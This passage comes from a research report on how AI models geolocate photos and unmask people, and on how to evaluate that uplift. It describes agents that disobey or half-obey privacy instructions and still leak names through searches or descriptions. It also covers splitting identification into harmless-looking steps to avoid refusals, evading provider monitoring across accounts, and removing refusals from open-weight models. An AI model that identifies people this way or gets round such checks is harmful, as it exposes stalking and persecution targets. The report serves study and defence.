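They then compared the precision of each answer with the annotators' choice. A model over-disclosed if its answer was more precise than the annotators thought appropriate, and under-disclosed if it was less precise. They also measured exposure, which is how often a model gave an exact place for a photograph whose owner did not seem to want to share the location:

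| Model | Over-disclosed, plain question | Under-disclosed, plain question | Exposure, plain question | Exposure, step by step | Exposure, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 47.5% | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 46.8% | 56.0% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 8.3% | 38.1% | 49.4% | 81.5% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 34.7% | 97.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.0% | 22.8% | 14.1% | 70.4% | 80.1% |
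| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 5.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

When asked a plain question, GPT-5 revealed too much for nearly half of the photographs. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed too much far less often, but it revealed too little for 39.2%, including many that showed a place the owner seemed happy to share. No model did well on both counts. The best, o3, chose the same level of disclosure as the annotators for 49.7% of the photographs, only slightly better than a program that refused every request, which would have matched them for about 40%.

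The step-by-step questions had the largest effect on o3. Its exposure rose from 34.7% to 97.2%, although these were questions without tricks that a curious person might ask. When the questions were adversarial, its exposure fell to 16.8%. It probably detected that the request was suspicious, since it responded cautiously to nearly everything and under-disclosed for 45.6% of the photographs. This gives little protection, because an attacker can ask the ordinary questions instead.

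Adversarial requests made some other models stop distinguishing between photographs. A model that always gave an exact place would over-disclose for about 60% of these photographs and never under-disclose. GPT-4.1 over-disclosed for 60.6% and GPT-5 for 61.1%, and neither ever under-disclosed.

Claude Sonnet 4 held up under all three ways of asking, with one exception. When annotators wanted a photograph's location withheld, the model revealed a more precise location than they allowed in 20.4% of cases after a plain question and in 37.7% after the step-by-step questions. It seldom gave the exact place, but the country alone might be enough to help someone looking for a refugee.

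Exposure measures how precise an answer is, not whether it is correct. In the step-by-step test, GPT-5 had an exposure of 91.8% but came within 1 km of the true location for only 31.4% of all photographs. Many of the exact places it named must have been wrong, and a wrong address can lead an angry person to somebody else's home.

Some of the models' restraint may also come from lack of skill. GPT-4.1-mini gave an exact place in 18.5% of the cases that count towards exposure, while the larger GPT-4.1 did so in 36.2%. Yang et al. think the smaller model abstained more because it was less sure. If they are right, this restraint will disappear as models improve. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

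How often a model answers also depends on the photographs. GPT-4o answered for only 13% of the DoxBench pictures, but here it over-disclosed almost as often as GPT-5.

Part of the problem is that some models are better at choosing how precise an answer should be than at answering with that precision. When Yang et al. gave GPT-5 the annotators' guidelines and asked it to choose one of the three levels, its choice matched theirs on 64.7% of the photographs. When it answered the question instead, the precision of its answers matched theirs on only 45.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 66.6% and 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well both ways (47.8% and 49.3%).

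The models became more cautious when a face was visible, but much less so than the annotators. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 tended to reveal too much about pictures with faces and too little about pictures without them, the opposite of what a privacy rule should do. Showing a model similar photographs with the right decisions helped, and three such examples cut GPT-5's over-disclosure by 24.9%. A company would need a large stock of labelled pictures to do this for whatever its users upload.

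### Telling an agent not to identify anyone

A company that builds a service on someone else's model can add its own instructions, which the model receives before the user's request. Wen and Li tested whether such an instruction could stop search-enabled agents from naming people. Using the 143 synthetic interviews from their masking test, they told 12 model configurations not to identify the speaker. The task was still to name the speaker, so the two instructions conflicted.

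Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any of the changes to the text had achieved. But the average combines models that obeyed completely with models that hardly obeyed at all:

| Configuration | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
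| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 84.6% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% |

GPT-5 Mini mostly followed the privacy instruction when it reasoned at length and mostly ignored it otherwise. GPT-5.6 Terra showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with an accuracy of 13.3% when its reasoning was off. A company that reduces reasoning to save money may therefore also make its model less likely to follow a privacy instruction.

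Accuracy understates how often the agents disobeyed, because it leaves out the wrong names. The agents named somebody in 727 of the 1,716 combinations of configuration and interview. Accuracy was 21.6% across all combinations, so about 371 of the 727 answers included the right person. The rest, about half, also broke the rule but named only people who had nothing to do with the interview. Llama 4 Maverick named somebody in 139 of its 143 interviews and was right in about 68.

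The other 989 answers withheld the name, but 58% of them still described the speaker in detail. In one, the agent replaced the name with a note about privacy, then gave a description that anyone could put into a search engine. It said the person was a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship.

Agents can also find a name and then leave it out of their answers. In 37% of the answers where an agent withheld the name, it had already appeared in the agent's search results. One agent sent eight queries, two of which contained the speaker's real name, and then returned an empty list. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 0% with the instruction, but Gemini had retrieved the name in 62% of the interviews and Terra in 18%. Gemini also described the evidence in nearly every answer, while Terra returned nothing.

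A name left in the search results does no immediate harm if the user sees only the final answer, but many services also show which pages an agent has read. The searches also send details about the person to another company. Wen and Li therefore argue that evaluators should examine what an agent retrieves as well as what it tells the user.

### Requests that look harmless

A refusal depends on the model detecting that a request is harmful, but much of the work of identifying someone resembles ordinary office tasks. In the LinkedIn attack by Lermen and colleagues, one model summarised a writer's posts and another compared short profiles, both of which a recruiter might ask for.

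In an early study of Anthropic's published interviews, Wen and Li split the task of identifying people into steps that never mentioned identifying anyone. The last step was a search for published work that fitted a description. The model doing that search cannot tell a stalker's request from a librarian's search for a half-remembered book. Wen and Li report that splitting the task this way avoided triggering refusals.

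Sometimes a model identifies people without being asked to, so there is no harmful request to refuse. In tests by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 often matched anonymous records to named people when the user asked only for an ordinary analysis.

### Good reasons to ask

Many people have good reasons to identify a person or a place. A newspaper that receives a picture of soldiers firing on a crowd has to find out where it was taken before printing it. Under the VLM-GeoPrivacy guidelines, a model should withhold that location because the picture shows a politically sensitive event. This rule protects the people in the crowd but also makes it harder to document what happened to them.

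In its deep research system card, OpenAI also reports that an outside tester used the agent to find the social media accounts and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI lists this as a risk because the answer could help someone join the group. A reporter investigating the group would need the same answer and might ask for it in the same words.

The model usually has only the request and the picture, so it can't check whether someone who claims to be a journalist is really a stalker. For this reason, OpenAI has partly moved away from judging users' intentions. Since GPT-5, it has trained its models to produce "safe completions", which help as far as the rules allow and leave out the dangerous details. OpenAI argues that a simple choice between helping and refusing works badly for subjects such as biology, where a general explanation may be safe but detailed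 instructions may not be.

Partial answers suit locations fairly well, because a model can name the country or city and leave out the street, as the middle level in VLM-GeoPrivacy requires. They suit names less well, because no part of a name is harmless to give. The agents that withheld the biochemical engineer's name in effect gave a partial answer by describing the engineer, and the description was enough to find the person.

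### Models that anyone can run

Refusals are weakest in open-weight models because the person running the model also controls its instructions. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can leave out the instruction not to identify people, and without that instruction, the model was as accurate as any in Wen and Li's test.

Users can also train an open-weight model further. This could remove refusals its developer built in, and Dasanaike showed that it can teach even a tiny model to sort voters by race. A refusal by OpenAI or Google therefore doesn't prevent an intelligence service with its own computers from doing this work. It matters more for someone like a jealous former husband, who will probably use the chatbot already on his phone.

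### Monitoring how people use a model

A company can also look for patterns across many requests, since a single request may look innocent. For example, a user who asks forty times in a week where photographs of the same woman were taken may be following her.

OpenAI describes several such safeguards in the GPT-5.6 card. Classifiers monitor the activity inside its two larger models and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe answers, or look for patterns that only appear across several conversations. The card presents these systems mainly as protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons. They could in principle also detect attempts to track somebody, though the forty questions would be harder to distinguish from those of a family sorting its holiday pictures.

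With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring whenever the model uses tools such as web search. The monitor looks for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by the model that its users or developers did not want. It might not flag an agent that unmasks an anonymous critic at its user's request, because the agent is doing what the user wanted. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more often when users have been flagged as potentially high risk, which would help against a stalker the company had already identified.

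To monitor for users who are trying to track people down, a company has to examine its customers' requests, including those from journalists, lawyers and dissidents who need confidentiality. An attacker can evade monitoring by spreading the work over several accounts and companies, or by using an open-weight model for the suspicious parts. Monitoring will therefore catch careless users more often than a government department that has planned the search.

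### Steering a model towards the right level of detail

Chen and colleagues proposed a different response in October 2026. They examined models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model calculates while it processes a picture and a question. They wanted to know whether models fail to detect that a photograph is sensitive, or detect it and answer anyway.

They took each model's hidden state just before it wrote the first word and used a simple statistical method to predict which of the three VLM-GeoPrivacy levels the annotators had chosen. For Llama 3.2 11B, the predictions matched the annotators' choices on 58.4% of the photographs, while the model's own answers matched on 38.7%. For the other three models, the gap was 10 to 26 percentage points. So the models contained information about how sensitive a picture was but did not use it well. Similarly, GPT-5 chose better levels when it had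 to pick one from a list.

The method that Chen and colleagues built on this finding has two steps. The first places each new photograph on a line that runs from "reveal the exact place" to "reveal nothing". If **h** is the model's hidden state for the photograph, **m** is the average hidden state over the labelled examples and **a** is the direction of the line, the position is

*u* = (**h** − **m**) · **a**.

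They find **a** by averaging the hidden states for each of the three levels, then combining the direction from the first average to the second with the direction from the second to the third. Two thresholds divide the line into three sections, one for each level.

The second step changes the hidden state while the model writes its answer. If *u* falls in the section for revealing nothing, the program adds a fixed set of numbers that makes the answer vaguer. The researchers calculate these numbers from the difference between the hidden states behind the model's vaguest answers and those behind its country- or city-level answers. If *u* falls in the section where the exact place is acceptable, the program adds a different set that makes the answer more specific. In the middle section, it adds nothing. None of this requires retraining the model.

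They tested this on 243 photographs that they had not used to build it. This table shows the two models that over-disclosed most at the start, compared with a written privacy policy in the instructions and with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on good answers:

| Model and method | Matched the annotators | Over-disclosed | Under-disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B, unchanged | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
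| With a written policy | 48.8% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| With steering | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| With fine-tuning | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B, unchanged | 38.7% | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| With a written policy | 35.4% | 23.9% | 40.7% |
| With steering | 54.3% | 28.0% | 17.7% |
| With fine-tuning | 60.5% | 12.3% | 27.2% |

With the written policy, Llama disclosed less about everything and revealed too little twice as often as before. Steering reduced both over-disclosure and under-disclosure for Llama and barely increased under-disclosure for Qwen3.5. Fine-tuning protected people better in both models but made their answers unnecessarily vague more often. On the other two models, steering matched the annotators slightly more often than fine-tuning did.

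Steering also did little damage to the models' other abilities. Scores on three general tests of image understanding fell by less than 3 percentage points in 11 of 12 comparisons, and by 4.3 points in the twelfth. Fine-tuning did much more damage in at least one case. InstructBLIP, the oldest of the four models, answered 74.95% of everyday questions about pictures correctly with steering but 43.85% after fine-tuning.

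The protection is still weak for the photographs that matter most, those whose location the annotators wanted withheld. With steering, both models in the table still revealed too much for more than half of them (54.2% for Qwen3.5 and 53.1% for Llama). One reason is that the first step picked the right level for only about 60% of photographs on average. The second step fails too, since the models matched the annotators only 65–74% of the time even when the researchers supplied the correct level for every photograph.

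For Qwen3.5, changing the hidden state may have been unnecessary. When Chen and colleagues kept the first step but told the model in words how much to reveal, its answers matched the annotators on 65.4% of the photographs, and over-disclosure fell to 17.7%. Steering worked better than written instructions for the other three models. Qwen3.5 is the newest of the four, so written instructions may be enough for models that follow them well, provided something else decides how much to reveal.

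Chen and colleagues also tried the method on DoxBench, after recalculating the directions from some of its photographs. They decided that a model should reveal no location for pictures taken at or near a home, only the country or city for pictures of people in public places, and the exact place for pictures without people. Steering raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 13.9% to 37.0% and Llama's from 19.8% to 29.7%. But about 64% of the test photographs were taken at or near a home, so a program that refused every request would have scored about 64%, higher than any of the four steered models.

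The method assumes that the attacker can send questions to a model but can't access its internal workings. This holds for someone using a company's chatbot, but someone running an open-weight model can switch the steering off. All four models tested are small and open-weight, the largest with 11 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether steering would work as well on a model like GPT-6 Astra. The comparison also used the same question for every photograph, so it didn't test a user who narrows the location down step by step, which is how o3 came to reveal nearly everything.

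## Measuring uplift over what an adversary can already do

A refusal to identify someone protects that person only if the asker can't easily get the same answer another way. A stalker whom a chatbot refuses to help may still be able to use a face search engine, hire a private detective or spend a weekend searching. The harm a model adds therefore depends on what people could already do without it.

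Organisations disagree about what counts as uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) focuses on bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one version of a model to the next. By that definition, a new model could show large uplift even if it helped a stalker no more than a search engine does.

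### Success, time and cost

Measuring uplift over an alternative takes two conditions, one with the model and one with the best thing people could use instead. Let *p* be the share of attempts that name the right person, *T* the average time per attempt and *C* the average cost per attempt. With a subscript 1 for the model and 0 for the alternative, the three forms of uplift are:

success uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀

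time uplift = *T*₀ / *T*₁

cost uplift = (*C*₀ / *p*₀) / (*C*₁ / *p*₁)

*C* / *p* is the cost per correct identification. It is higher than the cost per attempt because failed attempts cost money too.

A model can add nothing to success and still cut the cost a hundredfold. Suppose a ministry wants to unmask its anonymous critics and has $10,000 to spend:

| | Investigator | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
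| Attempts that name the right person | 60% | 60% |
| Cost per attempt | $200 | $2 |
| Cost per correct identification | $333 | $3.33 |
| Critics found for $10,000 | 30 | 3,000 |

The success uplift is zero, but the ministry finds a hundred times as many people. The $2 figure is realistic, since Lermen and colleagues paid $1–4 per attempt. The $200 figure is a guess at the price of a few hours of professional work.

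Checking the model's answers can remove most of the cost uplift. Suppose the model names somebody in 80% of its attempts, and an official spends $50 worth of time checking each name. The average cost of an attempt rises to $42 and the cost per correct identification to $70. If the investigator's $200 already includes checking, the cost uplift falls from 100 to about 5. A ministry willing to arrest the wrong people can skip the checks and keep the full uplift.

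Real results follow this pattern. An agent built by Paleka, Lermen and colleagues matched professional investigators for far less money. Staab and colleagues estimated that inferring personal facts from Reddit posts cost a hundredth as much with language models as with human labellers, and took 1/240 of the time. Their test could not have shown the models to be more accurate than the labellers, because the labellers' own answers served as the ground truth. If GPT-4 had correctly inferred something that the labellers got wrong, the test would have marked it as a mistake. Unlike the models, the labellers could also see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases.

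### The choice of baseline

The same model can give one person a large uplift and another almost none, so a study's result can depend on whom it recruits. People differ greatly, for example, in how well they can locate photographs. *GeoAgent* (2026) reports results for a small group of people who located street-level images while thinking aloud, in return for lunch coupons. Their average errors ranged from 1,720 km to 3,751 km. Even the person with the smallest error named the right city only 4.3% of the time, and two small models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash, did far better. But *GeoRC* (2026), which collected the reasoning of expert geolocators, suggests that experts and models may be close in accuracy.

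Older software can also be a misleading baseline. The classical attack in the LinkedIn test found almost nobody at high precision, which makes the language models' advantage look very large. But few people would have used that software on ordinary forum posts. The realistic alternative was to read the posts, and a patient reader might have found many of the same accounts.

A state agency has the strongest baseline. If it can order a platform to hand over the name and internet address behind an account, it has little need to use a model to compare the account with LinkedIn profiles. The model might still help it with foreign platforms that ignore its orders, or with choosing which of a million accounts to ask about. A jealous former husband has no such powers and may be unable to afford an investigator, so the model may add more to what he can already do.

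The major studies used very different baselines, and each leaves something open:

| Study | What the models were compared with | What the comparison cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staab and colleagues | The researchers' own labels | Any gain in success over a careful reader |
| Lermen and colleagues, LinkedIn test | Older matching software | Any gain over an investigator |
| Lermen and colleagues, web agent | An estimate that people could need hours | How much time or money the agent saves |
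| Luo and colleagues | 268 untrained people with internet search | Any gain for a trained investigator |
| Wen and Li | The same models without web search | Whether a person with a search engine would do as well |
| Dasanaike | Software that uses surname tables | Any gain over somebody who knows the local names |

These studies all tested the model alone, so none measured how much better people do with it than without it. A person using the model might do worse than the model alone by ignoring a correct answer, or better by spotting a wrong one.

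### A trial with four groups

A randomised controlled trial can measure how much the model helps the people who use it. The researchers recruit volunteers who agree to be searched for, so that the researchers know the right answers and expose nobody against their will. They give each participant an anonymous post or photograph by one of these volunteers and a few hours to identify that volunteer. They randomly assign participants to different tools, so that skilled searchers are likely to be spread evenly between the groups.

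Four groups are enough to separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. The success rates here are invented:

| Group | Tools | Right person found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search only | An ordinary search engine without AI | 10% |
| Specialist tools | Search, plus face search and people-search websites | 18% |
| Public model | Search, plus the model as the company sells it | 14% |
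| Unrestricted model | Search, plus a version that does not refuse | 25% |

The unrestricted model raises success by 15 percentage points over search alone, which measures its capability. The public model raises it by only 4 points because its safeguards remove the other 11. In this example, the safeguards prevent most of the potential harm. A stalker who can pay for specialist tools would do better with those than with the public model.

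The two versions of the model must be the same except for the safeguards. If the researchers used an open-weight model as the unrestricted version, the 11 points would also include any difference in skill between the models. They would probably need the developer's help to get a matching pair.

Wen and Li made a similar comparison without human participants when they told agents not to identify anyone. The fall in accuracy measures the effect of that instruction but not the remaining uplift, because nobody knows how many of those interviewees a person could have identified with a search engine.

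A fifth group might have both the specialist tools and the unrestricted model, because combining them, as in I-XRAY, could provide more uplift than either alone.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group depends mainly on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. They usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. They also usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. An approximate formula is:

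*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 10% to 25%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 97,

or about 100 people in each group and 400 in the whole trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter 0.5% level for new claims, which would raise the number to about 165 per group.

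Smaller differences take far more people:

| Comparison | Success rates | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted model and search only | 25% and 10% | about 100 |
| Unrestricted model and public model | 25% and 14% | about 200 |
| Public model and search only | 14% and 10% | about 1,030 |

With 100 people per group, the trial would miss the public model's 4-point uplift about six times out of seven. The company could then truthfully report no statistically significant uplift, even though the model raised a stalker's chance of success by two-fifths. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, therefore recommends being clear about what a trial has enough power to detect.

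Many published trials are smaller than this. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The median study had 110 participants in total. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one laboratory trial with only five people in each group. With groups that small, a difference in a yes-or-no outcome is statistically significant at the 5% level only if at least four more people succeed in one group than in the other.

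Fewer participants are needed if each one tries to find several volunteers. If one participant makes *m* attempts, those attempts count as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ measures how similar one participant's results are. With ten attempts each and a ρ of 0.2, each participant is equivalent to about 3.6 people making one attempt each, so 28 participants could replace 100. The analysis would also have to allow for some volunteers being easier to find than others.

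### Lessons from other trials

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to identify somebody with or without a general-purpose model. The closest experiments test face matching. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people to judge whether pairs of pictures showed the same person. The participants first worked alone and then saw the decisions of a simulated face-matching system that was right 95% of the time. Most improved, but on average they still did worse than the system alone.

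In earlier data that Carragher and colleagues reanalysed, people's accuracy at matching faces rose from 75.8% to 85.0% when they used a system that was 97.6% accurate. They sometimes overruled its correct answers and accepted its mistakes. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that made no mistakes on the study's pictures, but none of the participants matched its accuracy. A tool's score can therefore overstate what its users achieve. However, these systems only gave a verdict on whether two faces matched. Everyone in the study by Carragher and colleagues also worked unaided first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

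Researchers have run larger trials in biology and cybersecurity, and these show several ways an identification trial could go wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet without AI, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

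This was weak evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had chosen the trial's size by assuming that 40.4% would succeed with the models and 18.8% without them. But so few people succeeded that the result is compatible with the models cutting success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. An identification trial would have the same problem if its volunteers were so careful that hardly anyone could find them. A small pilot should show whether the volunteers are too hard or too easy to find.

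Measuring partial progress also helps. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher among people with models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring progress at several points instead of giving one verdict on whether uplift occurred. An identification trial could record whether participants found the right city or employer, and how many candidates they had left. Someone who has narrowed 500,000 people down to ten has made most of the progress toward an identification, even without finding a name.

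Participants may also use a model badly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems. Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to about 17% with them. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with models averaged 0.253.

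In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the participants who had access to models never uploaded an image. If participants in an identification trial also failed to upload the photograph, the trial would miss much of what the model can do. Training might help, though four hours of it did not solve the problem in Hong and colleagues' trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought that a complete novice might show little uplift today but succeed after six months of learning to use the tools, which is time a stalker may well have.

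Stalkers are also more motivated than most research participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that incentives may greatly affect performance, but that bonuses can tempt people in the control group to use AI secretly. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in the written tasks an hourly rate with no bonus, which gave them little reason to cheat but perhaps also little reason to persist. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, including the AI summaries in search engines, but 4 of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI for the study.

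The materials researchers give participants at the start can also hide uplift. On one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and novices with models scored no better than those without (0.534 against 0.582). The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the hard part, finding the information, although an accidental omission from the instructions may also have affected the scores. Similarly, an identification trial that gave everyone an organized file on the target would not measure how much a model helps in collecting the facts.

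Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, compared how much AI helped people with different levels of skill. They gave 157 participants hacking challenges, half of them with AI. On the easiest series of challenges, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

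Even in a large trial, average completion times can mislead if they include only participants who finish. If the model helps weaker participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times may raise the average for the group using the model, making it seem to save less time than it does. An identification trial should therefore count all participants, including those who run out of time.

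These trials provide little evidence of how well safeguards work. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. Zhang and colleagues used models with ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% of the people given those models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests. None of the trials included a second group using the same models under different safeguards, so nobody can tell how many successes the refusals prevented.

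Safeguards can also change during a trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model with an unchanged name had started refusing more often while the team was still designing its experiment. Such a change halfway through a four-group trial would alter the apparent effect of the safeguards, so the researchers would need the developer to keep both versions of the model fixed.

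### When automated tests are enough

Human trials are slow, and their results can soon be out of date. The hacking trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and RAND published it on 28 May 2026. Nearly all of the participants failed the harder challenges, even with AI. On 25 June, RAND published Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, in which researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, using models available in April. It solved every challenge with little guidance, taking less than an hour on each and costing less than $20 in total.

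The trial measured how much people gained from chatbots, while the later test let an agent do the work itself. Sperisen and colleagues showed without human participants that the trial's result no longer described what a novice could do. If the user only has to type a simple request and wait, the agent's success rate is a fair estimate of the user's.

AI models can now do much of the work of identification with little help from the user. The agents that Wen and Li tested did all the searching themselves, and a stalker would only have to supply the text and read the answer. Identification also needs no skilled laboratory work. The need for such work in biology is one reason why models' good scores on biology tests did not lead to similarly good results in the trial by Hong and colleagues. An automated test is less informative when the user has to choose between several names, judge a doubtful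 face match or knock on a door. People may also reject a correct answer, as they did in the face-matching experiments.

Automated tests of the model also can't measure the human baseline. Evaluators could measure it once, with people who have search or specialist tools but no AI, and then run each new model on the same volunteer targets. That would cost far less than repeating the whole trial, but would work only while the targets' web pages stayed much the same and the answers stayed out of the models' training data.

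The appropriate baseline also changes over time. As search engines and office software acquire AI features, a control group without AI becomes less realistic. But if evaluators compare people using each new model only with people using last year's, each step may look small while the total uplift grows large. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Reporting both comparisons would avoid it by measuring the total uplift over having no AI as well as what the latest model adds to current tools.

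## Designing an evaluation for the persecution of groups

The trials in the previous section measure how well someone can find one person, but a government that persecutes a minority wants a list of many people. Some governments have already bought software that helps make such lists, and people linked to them have asked chatbots for help with more such software. Those cases suggest what an evaluation should test.

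### What governments have bought and asked for

The longest record concerns the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-western China. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021) describes software that classifies faces on camera as Uyghur or not. Healy works for IPVM, an American firm that researches the surveillance industry. Companies often sell the classification software alongside face recognition, but it sorts people into groups without naming them. Developers have to train it separately on thousands of labelled Uyghur faces.

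Police forces far from Xinjiang wanted it too. Healy quotes tenders from Yulin in the south and Suqian in the east that required cameras to pick out Uyghurs. A Huawei report from January 2018 recorded that a "Uyghur alarm" from the face recognition company Megvii had passed a joint test. Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, offered police "real-time Uyghur warnings".

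Draft government guidelines from 2017 required ethnicity detection to be only 70% accurate, according to IPVM. Hikvision, the largest manufacturer, claimed at least 90% accuracy on a product page quoted in IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*. Few Uyghurs live in a city like Suqian, so even at 90% accuracy, nearly every alarm there would be false.

Hikvision told a Danish newspaper that it had removed the Uyghur-detection function. But The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes a $6 million contract from December 2022, in which a county on the island of Hainan bought a Hikvision product whose "Standard Configuration" included Uyghur detection.

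General-purpose models appear in more recent cases. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people it classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. Another user asked for project plans for a tool to scan social media for ethnic, religious and political content.

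Two more users asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not include the funders or the organisers. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not confirm whether any government had used the proposed tools.

In other cases, a model did the surveillance work itself. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes systems that people built with Claude to identify and monitor dissidents. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), the Chinese government used Claude to rate the political sensitivity of social media posts and pick possible targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning. One religious affairs intelligence operation shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, where an AI assistant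 produced thousands of investigations a month.

These reports cannot show how common such uses are. Companies describe only the users they catch, and much of the detail comes from what those users typed. Developers also cannot see what people do with models run on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives some evidence of this local use. It describes a user linked to Chinese police who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on a campaign against critics. Those status reports mentioned local copies of open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents.

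Nearly all of this evidence is about China, and none of it covers armed groups. A militia that has just taken a town has no national camera network or population register, so a model might help the militia more than it would help the Chinese police.

### Five steps from a crowd to a list

The cases suggest five steps that an evaluation should cover:

| Step | Documented request or use | What to measure |
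| --- | --- | --- |
| Find candidates | A tool to scan social media for religious and ethnic content | How many of the group's members the search collects |
| Label membership | Cameras that pick out Uyghur faces | Members and other people flagged |
| Name | A request for the organisers of a petition | Right and wrong names |
| Locate | Warnings about Uyghurs' travel | People placed at the right address or on the right journey |
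| Compile a list | A website with dissidents' personal details | Members exposed, people wrongly listed, and cost |

In the last step, compiling the list, somebody has to merge accounts that belong to the same person, decide what to do with doubtful cases and perhaps add relatives or colleagues. Each of these decisions can put another innocent person on the list.

Some persecutors can skip some of the five steps because of the information they already have. A police force with a register of residents already has names and addresses and lacks only the labels, while the operator of a camera network starts with faces. An evaluation should therefore start from several kinds of material, such as social media accounts, a list of names and a set of photographs.

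Tsaprazlis and colleagues define an attacker by what information they have, what they can infer and what they want. An evaluator could use the same three items to describe the attacker that a test represents. For example, the attacker might be a city's police force that has a voter roll and a model with web search, and wants the home address of everyone in a banned religious movement.

### Why testing the steps one at a time misleads

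Suppose police collect 100,000 social media accounts, each with a different owner, and 2,000 of the owners belong to the banned movement. A model labels the accounts with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, so it flags 1,600 members and 1,960 other people. An agent then tries to name the owners of the flagged accounts. It names 45% of them correctly, and 10% of the names it gives are wrong.

Those naming figures are close to what the best agents achieved in Wen and Li's test. The people in that test were unusually public, so the figures may be too high for ordinary residents.

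| | Members | Other people | Share who are members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts collected | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Accounts flagged | 1,600 | 1,960 | 45% |
| Owners named correctly | 720 | about 880 | 45% |
| Wrong names | almost none | about 180 | almost 0% |
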